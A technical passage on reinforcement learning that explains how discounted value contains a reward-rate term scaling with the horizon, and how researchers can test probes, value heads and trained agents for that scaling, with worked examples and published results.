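When episodes end, the multiplier on ρ depends on the time left, so no part of the value is the same in every state. Naik and colleagues give this as a limitation of their method, which subtracts the average reward. In an episodic task, they write, "the notion of long-term average reward is undefined", and the series with its state-independent term no longer holds. Treating a finished episode as an endless run of zero rewards would make the long-run rate 0 from every starting state, which is no more useful.

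When episodes end, adding a constant to every reward raises some states' values more than others, so it doesn't isolate reward rate here either. At γ = 0.99, one extra coin a day adds 63.4 to the value on the first day of a 100-day contract but only 9.6 when ten days remain. Adding a constant can also change which policy is best. Naik and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If we add 1 to every reward, each step gives a reward of 0, and all policies become equally good.

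What the agent can observe also affects whether a value head's estimates match the table. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents to balance a pole in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The agent's value estimates fell correctly as the end approached if it could see the time remaining, but stayed constant if it couldn't.

The size of such a constant depends on the learning method. In the 100-day contract, averaging complete returns gives 37.2 for γ = 0.99 and 48.9 for γ = 0.999, while temporal-difference learning gives 50.3 and 91.0. The temporal-difference values are higher because the method uses the same constant as the value of the next day, even when the next day is the last. In effect, it treats the contract as having a 1 per cent chance of ending each day, which gives ρ/(1−0.99γ).

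Sometimes designers use a time limit only for training and want the agent to behave as if the task continued. Pardo and colleagues recommend still including the discounted value of the last state in the learning update at a timeout. The agent then learns the value of the endless task from short episodes. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. Including or omitting the last state's value can determine whether a value estimate levels off near 100 or rises to 1,000.

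The next episode can also be counted as part of the same task. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the average reward per episode equals the average reward per step, taken over many episodes, times the average episode length. A long-run reward rate therefore exists if resets count as ordinary steps, but a value head that predicts rewards only up to the end of an episode doesn't include it. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) converted several standard episodic tasks into continuing ones, with a penalty for each reset, so that rewards after a reset also counted. Values in these versions again include a term for the reward rate.

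### Tasks with no way back

If the switching probability is zero, the firm stays busy or slack for ever, and the task has two recurrent classes. Irreversible choices produce the same structure. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, mention a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up, and one that takes a risky route and damages its parts. Tasks of this type are called multichain, and their series needs a rate for each state:

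V(s) = ρ(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + …

Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, define both the rate and the differential value this way.

A state that can still lead to either class has an intermediate rate. If a new worker has a 30 per cent chance of joining the busy firm and a 70 per cent chance of joining the slack one, the rate before the assignment is 1.3, although no worker earns 1.3 coins a day in the long run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses this difference between the average over many agents and one agent's long-run average. A correctly trained value head should still estimate the unassigned worker's value at about 130 when γ = 0.99, because value is an average over possible futures.

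Separate recurrent classes suit the scaling test well because the gap in value between them grows in the ratio 10:100:1,000, as the stationary law requires. But a run that enters one class never samples the other, so the tester needs several runs.

Whether the reward rate differs between states depends on the agent's policy as well as the task. Zurek and Chen point out that a poor policy can have different rates in different states even when the best policy has only one. Something similar happened when Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand up without ever resetting it. The humanoid stayed in a small, low-reward region for a long time, although the task allowed it to leave.

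### Agents that have to infer the rate

So far the worker has always known whether the firm was busy. Often an agent can only guess the context from recent rewards. Let b be the probability it assigns to context 1. If its actions don't affect the rewards or the switching, its value is a weighted average:

V(b) = bV₁ + (1−b)V₂.

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses this linear relation for tasks in which an animal only waits for rewards. The relation can be nonlinear if better information would change what the agent does.

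Suppose the worker's only income is tips of 1 coin, received on 60 per cent of days in a busy spell and 20 per cent in a slack one, and that tips are the only evidence of whether the spell is busy or slack. If the two spells start out equally likely, one tip raises the probability of a busy spell to 0.75, or 0.745 for the next day after allowing for a switch. The average daily income differs by 0.4 coins between the spells, so the expected value of future tips rises by 0.8 coins at γ = 0.9, 3.3 at γ = 0.99 and 4.7 at γ = 0.999. At the two higher discount factors, this increase is larger than the tip itself.

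If the agent is unsure which context it is in, the slope of value against the true local rate is smaller. Let b be the agent's probability that it is in context 1. If b averages 0.8 in context 1 and 0.2 in context 2, the average gap in value between the contexts is 0.6 of the full gap. For a unit difference in rates and p = 0.01, the gap shrinks from 8.5, 33.6 and 47.7 at the three discount factors to 5.1, 20.1 and 28.6. An agent with no memory and no other clue to the context gives both contexts the same value, so the gap is zero at every horizon. Plotting value against the agent's expected rate, bρ₁ + (1−b)ρ₂, recovers the full slope.

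There is some evidence that mice form such weighted expectations. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, trained 11 mice on blocks of five trials in which the same odour came before either 1 or 10 microlitres of sugar water, then added rare blocks with amounts in between. A model that mixed the two trained amounts, weighted by each context's probability, predicted the mice's licking better than a model with one running expectation. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options while a hidden state switched at random, a setup closer to the worker's firm. Models that updated probabilities by Bayes' rule again fitted their choices best.

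An artificial agent can be designed to compute context probabilities. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) describes a method that does this and passes the probabilities to the policy along with the state. Networks can also learn to represent these probabilities without being designed to. Hennig and colleagues trained networks that had memory, and the networks were trained only to estimate value. After training, a linear readout of their activity explained 61 and 67 per cent of the variance in the ideal probabilities in two tasks, up from 38 and 41 per cent before training.

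An agent may also be unprepared for any change and have to relearn its values. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) describes a trade-off between responding quickly to a change and ignoring noise. If every reward rises by 1, the simplest temporal-difference learner, with one estimate for all states and a learning rate of 0.1, raises its estimate over 1,000 steps by 10.0 at γ = 0.9, 63.2 at γ = 0.99 and 95.2 at γ = 0.999. An extra reward of 1 per step would add almost exactly the same amounts in an episode of 100 steps, which is the learning rate times the number of learning steps. A tester who measured this agent too early could therefore mistake slow learning for a 100-step time limit.

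### Writing down the right prediction

For an agent that has finished learning, one formula covers two switching contexts in an episode with a visible clock and n steps left. Let g = γ(1−2p), and let k be the difference between the agent's average b in context 1 and its average b in context 2 at that point in the episode. The predicted gap in value is

k(ρ₁ − ρ₂)(1−gⁿ)/(1−g).

In a task that never ends, gⁿ is zero. The tester can get p by counting switches. The task sets the episode length, but the tester also has to check how the training code treats timeouts and whether the agent sees the clock. If the agent observes the context directly, k is 1. Otherwise the tester can estimate k by giving an ideal Bayesian observer the same observations, though a real agent may do worse.

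With p = 0.01, 100 steps left, k = 0.6 and a unit difference in local rates, the predicted gaps at horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 5.1, 19.2 and 25.2. Since k multiplies all three, their ratios don't depend on it. The gap should grow by a factor of 3.8 between horizons of 10 and 100 but only 1.3 between 100 and 1,000, so the shorter pair would make the better test in this task.

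## What it means for a probe to scale with the horizon

If a signal inside an agent is discounted value, its response to a change in reward rate should grow in proportion to the horizon, whereas a signal that tracks the reward rate should respond equally at every horizon. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward raises discounted value by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99, but raises the reward rate by 0.1 in both cases.

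When linear probes are fit to value at several discount factors, their weights grow with the horizon even if the network computes no values, so this growth alone is not evidence that it does. An informative test uses the agent's own value heads, or separate agents that learned with different discount factors. Unless credited to a source, the derivations below are new here and follow from the series for discounted value.

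### Why probes fitted to value always grow

Suppose a researcher records one network's activations in many jobs with different reward rates, and calculates the true value of each state at γ = 0.9. The researcher fits a probe to predict these values from the activations, using least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest squared error. The researcher then fits a second probe on the same activations, using the true values at γ = 0.99.

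Let X be a matrix with one row of activations for each recorded step, plus a column of ones for the probe's constant. If y is the list of targets, the least-squares weights are

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Everything in front of y depends only on the activations. Doubling the targets therefore doubles the weights, and the probe for the sum of two targets is the sum of their separate probes. Since the target is V = ρH + h + c/H + …, the weights must be

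w(γ) ≈ a/(1−γ) + b,

where a is the probe for reward rate and b is the probe for differential value. The missing terms shrink as the horizon grows. If the activations were random numbers, a and b would be fits to noise, and moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 would still multiply a by ten.

For example, take the worker's original job and the second job, which adds an allowance of 1 coin a day. Suppose a network has only three units. One is on in the job with the allowance, one is on on payday, and one is on on the day after payday. The network could copy all of this from its input without predicting anything. A probe can still fit value perfectly in both jobs, with these weights:

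| Unit | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Job with allowance | 10 | 100 |
| Payday | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Day after payday | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, has the same property if the penalty stays fixed across discount factors. If the researcher tunes the penalty separately for each one, the property holds only approximately.

The value probe also turns towards the rate probe as γ approaches 1, because a/(1−γ) outgrows b. If a and b are at right angles and b is ten times as long as a, the angle between the two probes is 45 degrees at γ = 0.9, about 6 degrees at γ = 0.99 and 0.6 degrees at γ = 0.999. This narrowing follows from the targets alone, so it is not evidence that value and reward rate share a representation at long horizons.

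If the recordings come from a single job, the reward rate never varies. The probe's constant then supplies the whole rate term, a is zero, and the other weights hardly change with γ. So whether the weights grow depends on which jobs the researcher recorded.

Comparing how well the probes fit doesn't reliably identify which discount factors the model uses, either. The grid-world decoders in *From Memories to Maps* had their lowest test error at γ = 0.4, where value falls off so fast that it only distinguishes states within a step or two of the reward. A decoder can predict such values from location alone, even if the model doesn't use that discount factor.

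### Comparing an agent's own value heads

In the agents Fedus and colleagues trained, each head multiplies the shared activations by its own weights, adds its own constant and applies a simple nonlinearity. The agents learned these weights during training, so the researcher has not built the horizon into them by choosing a target.

The researcher records the shared activations in the same state under two reward rates and subtracts one set from the other. Multiplying this difference by each head's weights gives the part of the change in that head's output that comes from the activations. If the heads are accurate and linear, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step should give a change of 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. Both heads receive the same activations, so the tenfold increase must come from their weights.

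The result shows that the heads output value and that the shared layer contains information about the reward rate. It doesn't show that the shared layer contains value, because the layer could hold only an estimate of the rate, which one head multiplies by 10 and the other by 100.

The researcher has to compare two reward rates because a head's constant can supply the rate term. If the agent has only ever done the worker's original job, the head at γ = 0.99 could have a constant of 100 and weights that extract only differential value from the activations. The head would then output correct values even though no activation encoded the rate term.

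Designers sometimes deliberately put the average value into the head's constant. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues did this in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) for the Atari game Skiing, where the agent receives a large negative reward at every step. When value estimates started near zero, training could take 500 million frames to get the average value right. Starting the constant at the average return avoided this delay.

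A researcher can't read the rate term directly off the constant. Naik and colleagues point out that the constant's learned value depends on all the head's other inputs and in general isn't ρ/(1−γ). Suppose three units mark the three days of the pay cycle, so exactly one is always on. Adding 5 to each unit's weight and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves every output the same. Comparing jobs with different reward rates avoids this problem, because a single constant can't supply two different rate terms.

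Another drawback of sharing a network between value heads is that the head with the longest horizon can dominate changes to the shared features. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) found this in a simplified model. With the paper's Atari settings, a γ = 0.99 head had 11.6 times the effect of a γ = 0.9 head. A shared layer may therefore mostly reflect the longest horizon, which makes it a poor place to look for a short-horizon value signal.

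### Comparing agents trained at different discount factors

To classify a signal in a hidden layer, the researcher needs separate agents. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train agents that differ only in γ. Give each agent tasks with several additive reward shifts, and enough information to tell which shift applies.
2. Use the same rule in every agent to choose which activity to read, without fitting anything to discounted value.
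3. Measure how much the signal changes when the reward shift changes and the state stays the same.
4. Measure how much the signal changes between states when the reward shift stays the same.

Each shift should last for the whole run. If it comes and goes, the response should follow the law for switching contexts, which levels off at long horizons.

One suitable rule for the second step is to read single units. Another is to subtract the average activation on the day after payday from the average on payday, both in the job without a shift, and project all later activity onto the resulting direction. The direction will differ between networks, but the rule is the same and does not use γ.

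A probe's weights usually point in a different direction from the one in which activity changes. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so it gives a large negative weight to a unit with no signal. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) uses a similar linear example to show that a model's weights depend largely on the noise they have to cancel.

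In practice, a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the change in activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether inserting a hidden state into a fresh run of a language model would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the direction in which the activations changed was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The weights also depended more on which questions were used for training than the difference between average activations did.

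The researcher has to fix the rule for choosing the probe's direction before looking at the responses to reward shifts. Suppose a network stores reward rate in one direction and differential value in another. A probe that weights reward rate by 10 and differential value by 1 gives approximate value at γ = 0.9, and raising the weight on reward rate to 100 gives approximate value at γ = 0.99. A researcher who is free to choose the direction can therefore find a value signal with any horizon, whichever discount factor the agent learned with.

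Agents with different discount factors may also learn different policies, which would change both ρ and h. Training every agent to evaluate the same fixed policy avoids this, as does using a task with no choices, like the worker's job.

Che and colleagues trained four networks together on the same experience, at horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps, which is close to a suitable set for this test. But each network also receives the activations of the one with the next-shorter horizon, so a signal in the 100-step network may originate in the 35-step one. They also ran a version without this transfer, which would suit the test better. These networks act as control heads, though, so they may evaluate different policies.

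### A measure that does not depend on scale

Even if the agents follow the same policy, a researcher can't directly compare the size of their responses to a reward shift, because one network may represent one coin's worth of value by 1 unit of activity and another by 7. Networks trained from different random starting weights also don't have matching neurons, and a direction in one may correspond to a rotated direction in another.

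Some agents deliberately rescale value. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) multiplies rewards by 1−γ so that one model can represent values at every discount factor on the same scale. The rescaled value, (1−γ)V, equals ρ + (1−γ)h plus smaller terms. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises the rescaled value by 0.1 at every horizon, as it would a pure rate signal.

The remedy is to divide one response by another from the same network:

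ratio = (change in signal per unit of ρ, from an additive reward shift) ÷ (change in signal per unit of h, between states).

Suppose the signal is kV plus a constant, where k is any scale factor. An additive shift that raises the reward rate by 1 raises the signal by k/(1−γ). Moving to a state whose differential value is higher by 1, with the reward rate unchanged, raises the signal by about k. The ratio of the first increase to the second is about 1/(1−γ) for any k, including k = 1−γ, the case of rescaled rewards.

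If the signal is instead centred value, which is discounted value minus the rate term, it doesn't respond to the shift and its ratio is 0. A pure rate signal responds to the shift but is the same in every state, so the true denominator of its ratio is zero, and the measured ratio grows without bound as measurements become more precise.

Rotation doesn't matter, because the researcher takes both measurements along one direction within a network. Rotating all the activations would rotate that direction too.

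The next table gives the predictions for the worker's pay cycle. The shift adds 0.1 to every day's pay. The two states are payday and the day after, and their differential values differ by 2.

| Signal | Response to shift, γ = 0.9 | Response to shift, γ = 0.99 | Difference between states, γ = 0.9 | Difference between states, γ = 0.99 | Ratio, γ = 0.9 | Ratio, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
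| Raw value | 1 | 10 | 2.10 | 2.01 | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| Rescaled value, (1−γ)V | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| Centred value | 0 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |

On payday, for instance, the shift raises raw value from 11.07 to 12.07 at γ = 0.9 and from 101.01 to 111.01 at γ = 0.99. The ratios are slightly below 10 and 100 because the states differ in c as well as h. Dividing by the difference in centred value instead of h would make them exactly 10 and 100.

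Rescaled value and reward rate respond identically to the shift, so they can be distinguished only by how much each differs between states. At γ = 0.99, that difference is 0.02 for rescaled value and 0 for reward rate. If the recordings are noisy, the researcher may be unable to tell the two apart at long horizons. Using γ = 0.9 would work better, because the difference in rescaled value is then 0.21.

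For a pure rate signal, the denominator of the estimated ratio is only noise, so the estimate will jump between large positive and large negative numbers. Reporting both responses with their uncertainties is safer. The inverse ratio is also useful, because it is 1−γ for value and 0 for reward rate.

### Normalisation and other distortions

Many networks have normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard overall size. If the rate term becomes large, such a layer shrinks everything else, and further increases in the rate have less and less effect. Other nonlinearities can also flatten large responses. At γ = 0.99, changing the reward rate by 0.1 changes value five times as much as moving from the day after payday to payday, so flattening would shrink the response to the rate change more and make the ratio too small.

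The researcher can reduce this problem by making the two changes equal in size. They start on the day after payday and find the reward shift that raises the signal to its normal payday level. For a value signal, the required shift is 0.21 at γ = 0.9 and 0.020 at γ = 0.99. These figures hold under any distortion in which the same value always produces the same activity and higher values produce higher activity. Dividing the difference in h (2) by the required shift recovers the ratios of 9.5 and 99.5.

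For centred value, no shift is large enough. A rate signal needs no shift, because it is already at its payday level.

The matching method doesn't fully account for normalisation, because the layer's overall activity can differ in size between states for reasons unrelated to value. Recording just before the normalisation layer avoids this problem where the network's design allows it.

### Why add to rewards instead of multiplying them

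Like the worker's allowance, an additive reward shift changes the reward rate but not differential values. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that it also doesn't change any difference in discounted value between states or between actions. An agent in a continuing task therefore has no reason to change its policy after a shift.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the best policies unchanged, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, but it is less suitable here because it multiplies both ρ and h by that constant. If the worker's pay doubles, the reward rate rises by 1. Centred value contains no rate term, but it also changes, rising by about 1 on payday and falling by about 1 on the day after.

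In a job that pays 30 coins every thirtieth day, the error is large enough to reverse the conclusion. Doubling the pay raises the reward rate by 1 coin per day and, at γ = 0.9, raises the centred value on payday by 21. A researcher who attributed that increase to the change in rate would get a ratio of about 21, more than the 10 expected of raw value. At γ = 0.99 the ratio would be about 15. Averaging over a full cycle would remove the error, since centred values average zero, but adding a constant to each day's reward avoids it in every state.

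Even adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best in a task that ends, because it raises some states' values more than others.

The other situation arises when an agent alters its rewards before learning from them. Schaul and colleagues describe how Atari agents commonly clip rewards to between −1 and 1. In the worker's job, clipping turns the payment of 3 coins into 1, with or without a shift of 0.1. The other two days' pay still rises from 0 to 0.1, so the rate in the clipped rewards rises by only 0.067, and every differential value shrinks by 10 per cent. The researcher should add the shift after clipping, or calculate ρ and h from the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

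### What a mixed signal looks like

A unit or direction may combine value with a separate estimate of reward rate. If the signal is V + 50ρ, a one-unit shift in ρ changes it by H + 50, while a one-unit difference in h between states changes it by about 1. The ratio of these effects is 60 at γ = 0.9 and 150 at γ = 0.99, so it grows by a factor of only 2.5 even though the signal fully contains raw value.

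Raw value is the sum of centred value and the reward rate multiplied by the horizon H. At γ = 0.9, H is 10, so a signal that adds 10 times the reward rate to centred value is the same as raw value. The ratio of the two components in one network therefore can't identify the signal as raw value. That requires testing agents with other discount factors to see whether the multiplier changes with the horizon.

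The table gives the ratios for several mixtures, ignoring the small corrections from c.

| Signal | Horizon 10 | Horizon 100 | Horizon 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Raw value + 50 × rate | 60 | 150 | 1,050 |
| Centred value + 50 × rate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Value with 80 per cent of the rate term removed | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Value with imperfect learned centring | 5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

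If we plot the ratio against the horizon, raw value gives a line through the origin with a slope of 1. Adding a fixed amount of reward rate moves the line up without changing its slope. Centred value with the same addition gives a flat line. Removing part of the rate term lowers the slope, but the ratio still grows tenfold each time the horizon does, so the researcher needs the ratio itself as well as its growth.

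The last row comes from a special case in Naik and colleagues' analysis of an agent that learns an average reward from its prediction errors and subtracts it. If the agent visits every combination of state and action equally often, its average-reward estimate settles slightly below the true rate. The part of the rate term left in the values is ρ/(1−γ+κ), where κ depends on the learning settings and the number of states and actions. With κ = 0.1, the ratio levels off at 10 as the horizon grows. The ratio would also level off if reward rates switched between contexts, so the researcher also has to check that each shift lasted.

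These predictions assume that every network mixes rate and value in the same proportion. If one network combines 20 parts rate with one part value and another combines 80, the points won't fall on a line. Comparing several networks at each discount factor would show how much the proportion varies.

The immediate reward can also look like a mixture. It rises by 0.1 under a shift of 0.1, and it differs between payday and the other days. Comparing payday with the day after gives a ratio of 0.67 at every horizon, while comparing it with the day before gives 0.33. A value signal should give about the same ratio for every pair of states, so testing more than one pair can help distinguish the two. Prediction errors, which combine reward with a change in value, need separate predictions.

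### Controls

A probe can appear to read reward rate when it is only identifying individual jobs. In the earlier example with three units, the unit for the allowance job is only a label, but a probe can give it whatever weight that job's reward rate requires. The researcher should therefore fit the probe on some reward rates and test it on others. If the fitting data has shifts of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, a probe that reads the rate should give an intermediate answer for a shift of 0.2. Unrelated job labels would provide no basis for that answer.

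All the steps from one run should stay together in either the training data or the test data, because they share a reward rate and probably much else. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) kept each episode entirely in one set or the other when probing reinforcement-learning agents for the hidden state of simple known machines.

A different problem is that a flexible enough probe can fit arbitrary targets. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to address this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher trains a second probe on targets with no real connection to the activations and compares its accuracy with the original probe's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the difference as the original probe's selectivity.

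Reward rate and value are continuous, so a measure based on error suits them better than accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes shuffling the targets ten times and calculating

1 − (probe's error ÷ average error on shuffled targets).

The result is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than on shuffled targets.

For a rate probe, the shuffle should exchange whole runs, so that each run keeps a single reward rate. Shuffling individual steps would make the control task too hard and the real probe look better than it is. For a differential value probe, the shuffle should exchange states within a job.

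The choice of shuffle can change the apparent result. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* scored 0.84 on average in one model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Control probes that could succeed only by working out a hidden state's position in the text scored 0.62, so part of the 0.84 could reflect information about position rather than the answer. In the worker's job, time since the last payment could raise a probe's score in the same way.

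Shuffling also shows the flaw in comparing value probes across discount factors. If the researcher shuffles the reward rates between runs, recalculates the values and fits the probes again, the weights still follow a/(1−γ) + b, so they grow with the horizon even though the targets now have the wrong rates.

A signal that passes these checks may still have no effect on the agent. The researcher can test this by changing the activity along the chosen direction. Pushing a value signal by the amount that a reward shift of 0.1 normally produces should raise the output of the agent's value head by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99. A push that raises the value of every option equally shouldn't change the agent's choices, so unchanged choices wouldn't be evidence against a value signal in that case. Raising only one option's value should make the agent more likely to choose it.

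By contrast, if an agent uses a rate signal to decide how fast to work, raising the signal should make it finish errands sooner, as the worker does when each extra day means losing more pay.

The push needs a comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance will change a network's behaviour. Allchin compared changes along the decoded direction with random changes of the same size. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) also used directions learned from shuffled data. In their language-model agents, pushing activity along a value probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on choices. Pushing along directions learned from how activity naturally changed with value had more consistent effects, especially in later layers. So if a push along a probe's weights has no effect, the researcher should try the direction in which activity changes with value before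 concluding that the agent doesn't use the signal.

Finally, the researcher needs several networks at each discount factor, trained from different random seeds. Thousands of recorded steps from one network can make its ratio precise, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same ratio. Allchin measured how far probes exceeded a simple baseline in five networks with identical settings. In one task the average advantage was 0.20 ± 0.11. With only one network at γ = 0.9 and one at γ = 0.99, a researcher couldn't separate the effect of the discount factor from this variation.

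## What experiments with learning agents show

If a learned value contains the rate term, multiplying it by 1−γ should give roughly the agent's reward rate, whichever discount factor the agent used. In small agents that store a separate number for every state or action, the two match closely once the agents have finished learning, but at long horizons they often haven't finished. Most published results for deep networks measure how much reward the agent earns, which is only indirect evidence about its learned values.

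### The same task with and without the rate term

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms on the same task. One, Q-learning, estimates each action's value assuming that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. The other keeps a single estimate of the reward rate and subtracts it from each reward before updating its values, so it learns centred values.

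In the task, the agent repeatedly chooses between a printer loop, which gives a reward of 5 every fifth step, and a mail loop, which gives a reward of 20 every tenth step. The printer loop's reward rate is 1 per step and the mail loop's is 2. The table shows what each algorithm learned at γ = 0.99 for the two possible first actions.

| First action | Value from Q-learning | Centred value | Difference |
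|---|---|---|---|
| Printer loop | 186.509 | −13.349 | 199.858 |
| Mail loop | 191.070 | −8.787 | 199.857 |

Both algorithms learned to prefer the mail loop, so the difference should be that loop's rate term, 2 × 100 = 200, and it is within 0.1 per cent of that for both actions. Q-learning needed 10.3 million steps to settle, about ten times as many as the other algorithm, because it had to raise every value from zero to nearly 200. But nothing in this task is random, and both algorithms store each value separately, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

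Schneckenreither's algorithm also learns centred values at a second, lower discount factor, but it uses them to break ties rather than to find the reward rate. In the choice described earlier between a reward of 2 followed by 0 and a reward of 0 followed by 2, it learned centred values of 0.493 and 0.492 at γ = 0.999, which it treats as a tie. At γ = 0.8 it learned 0.555 and 0.145, which favour the earlier reward. The rate term is already gone, so the change between the two discount factors mainly reflects c, the coefficient that depends on when rewards arrive.

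### Learning the values of a fixed policy

Q-learning's values depend on which policy is best, and the best policy can change with the discount factor. Naik and colleagues avoided this complication in one experiment by fixing the policy. An agent moved left or right at random along a row of seven states. It received a reward of 7 for leaving the right end and 1 for leaving the left, and either exit returned it to the middle. The reward rate was 0.25 per step, so the rate term was 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99.

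All the estimates started at zero, so ordinary temporal-difference learning began with errors about as large as the rate term. A version that knew the true reward rate and subtracted it throughout began with much smaller errors, but the ordinary version eventually became just as accurate. The ordinary version must therefore have learned the rate term, the only difference between the two versions' targets. A third version, which had to estimate the reward rate, learned faster than the ordinary one but ended slightly less accurate because its estimate kept changing.

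The rate subtracted must also be the rate for the policy being evaluated. Naik and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that moved right 70 per cent of the time while it learned values for the random policy. A running average of its rewards settled near 0.5, the rate for its own behaviour. Subtracting 0.5 instead of the random policy's 0.25 lowers every value by 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and by 25 at γ = 0.99. The researchers got much closer to 0.25 by updating the rate estimate from prediction errors, with a correction for the difference between the two policies.

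### A queueing task at five discount factors

Naik and colleagues also report learned values from a task in which an agent manages access to a group of servers. Each job has one of four priorities, and accepting it earns a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on its priority. Rejecting a job earns no reward but keeps a server free for later. They trained the agent with Q-learning for 80,000 steps in each of 50 runs, with all values starting at zero and 10 per cent of actions chosen at random.

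The next table shows the values of the best action in the states the agent visited during the last tenth of training. Multiplying these values by 1−γ gives the implied reward rates.

| γ | Horizon | Learned value | Implied reward rate | Learned value with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.78 | 2.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.95 | 2.59 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26.57 | 2.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 267.91 | 2.68 | 0.42 |
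| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,434.47 | 1.43 | 0.51 |

As γ increases from 0.5 to 0.99, the learned value grows 56-fold, while the implied rate rises by only 12 per cent. Better policies may account for some of the rise in the rate, since an agent with a longer horizon has more reason to turn down a low-reward job and wait for a more valuable one.

At γ = 0.999 the implied rate falls to 1.43, because the agent had learned only a little over half of the rate term when training stopped. A worse policy can't explain the drop, since Q-learning is designed to estimate the value of the best policy however the agent behaves. The policy learned at γ = 0.99 would be worth about 2,680 at γ = 0.999, and the best policy must be worth at least as much.

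Comparing neighbouring discount factors gives a similar result. The slope of value against horizon is 2.72 between horizons of 2 and 5 and between 5 and 10, 2.68 between 10 and 100, and only 1.30 between 100 and 1,000. The estimated differential value also becomes inaccurate, jumping from −0.2 for horizons of 10 and 100 to 138 for horizons of 100 and 1,000. Differential value should average about zero over the states the agent visits, so a researcher could spot the error without knowing the true reward rate.

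These slopes come from separate training runs, not from two heads of one agent. The agents may have learned different policies, and Naik and colleagues chose the step size that gave the fastest learning. The agreement up to γ = 0.99 is good evidence that learned values contain the rate term, but it doesn't show how accurately two heads in one network would recover it.

With centring, the learned values stay below 0.6 at every horizon. At γ = 0.999 the figure is 0.51, about 0.02 per cent of the expected rate term.

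### When some states learn the rate term before others

The rate term is the same in every state only after learning has finished. Schneckenreither gives an example in which it differed widely between states during training. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, and each move gives a random reward between 0 and 8, minus 1 if the agent bumps into the edge. When the agent leaves the goal state in one corner, it receives 10 and lands in a random square. The best policy heads straight for the goal and averages a reward of 5.2 per step, so its rate term at γ = 0.99 is 520.

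After a million steps, Q-learning's values were nearly 400 in another corner of the grid but only about 101 at the goal. We would expect a value of 400 for an agent that wanders without reaching the goal, since the average reward per move is 4. The agent had visited that corner often enough to learn the rate term for wandering, but had not visited the goal often enough to learn any rate term there. It therefore had a reason to avoid the goal. Someone who read those values as differences between states would wrongly conclude that the goal, the best square in the grid, was one of the worst.

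In evaluation runs after 500,000 training steps, the Q-learning agents with γ = 0.99 earned an average reward of 3.44 per step, while agents that learned the reward rate separately earned 5.19. The latter agents estimated the rate at 5.215, close to the true value of 5.2.

The gap between the algorithms may partly reflect their settings. In a queueing task where the best possible average reward is 30 per step, Q-learning at first earned less than 0.5 because small errors in its large value estimates determined which actions it chose. Schneckenreither then let it treat actions with nearly equal values as ties, as the other algorithm already did, and Q-learning found a policy with the best possible average reward.

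### Deep networks

Wan and colleagues trained four widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots. They tried two changes that greatly increase the rate term, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 and adding 100 to every reward.

In a task where a humanoid robot has to run, SAC normally earned about 8 per step, which gives a rate term of about 800 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ would increase this term to about 8,000, and adding 100 to each reward would increase it to about 10,800. The table shows how each change affected performance, after subtracting the added 100. Changes are percentages of the agent's usual advantage over random actions, so −100 per cent means the agent did no better than random actions.

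| Algorithm | γ raised to 0.999 | Same, with centring | 100 added to rewards | Same, with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −3% | −106% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% | −132% | −8% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% | −114% | −3% |
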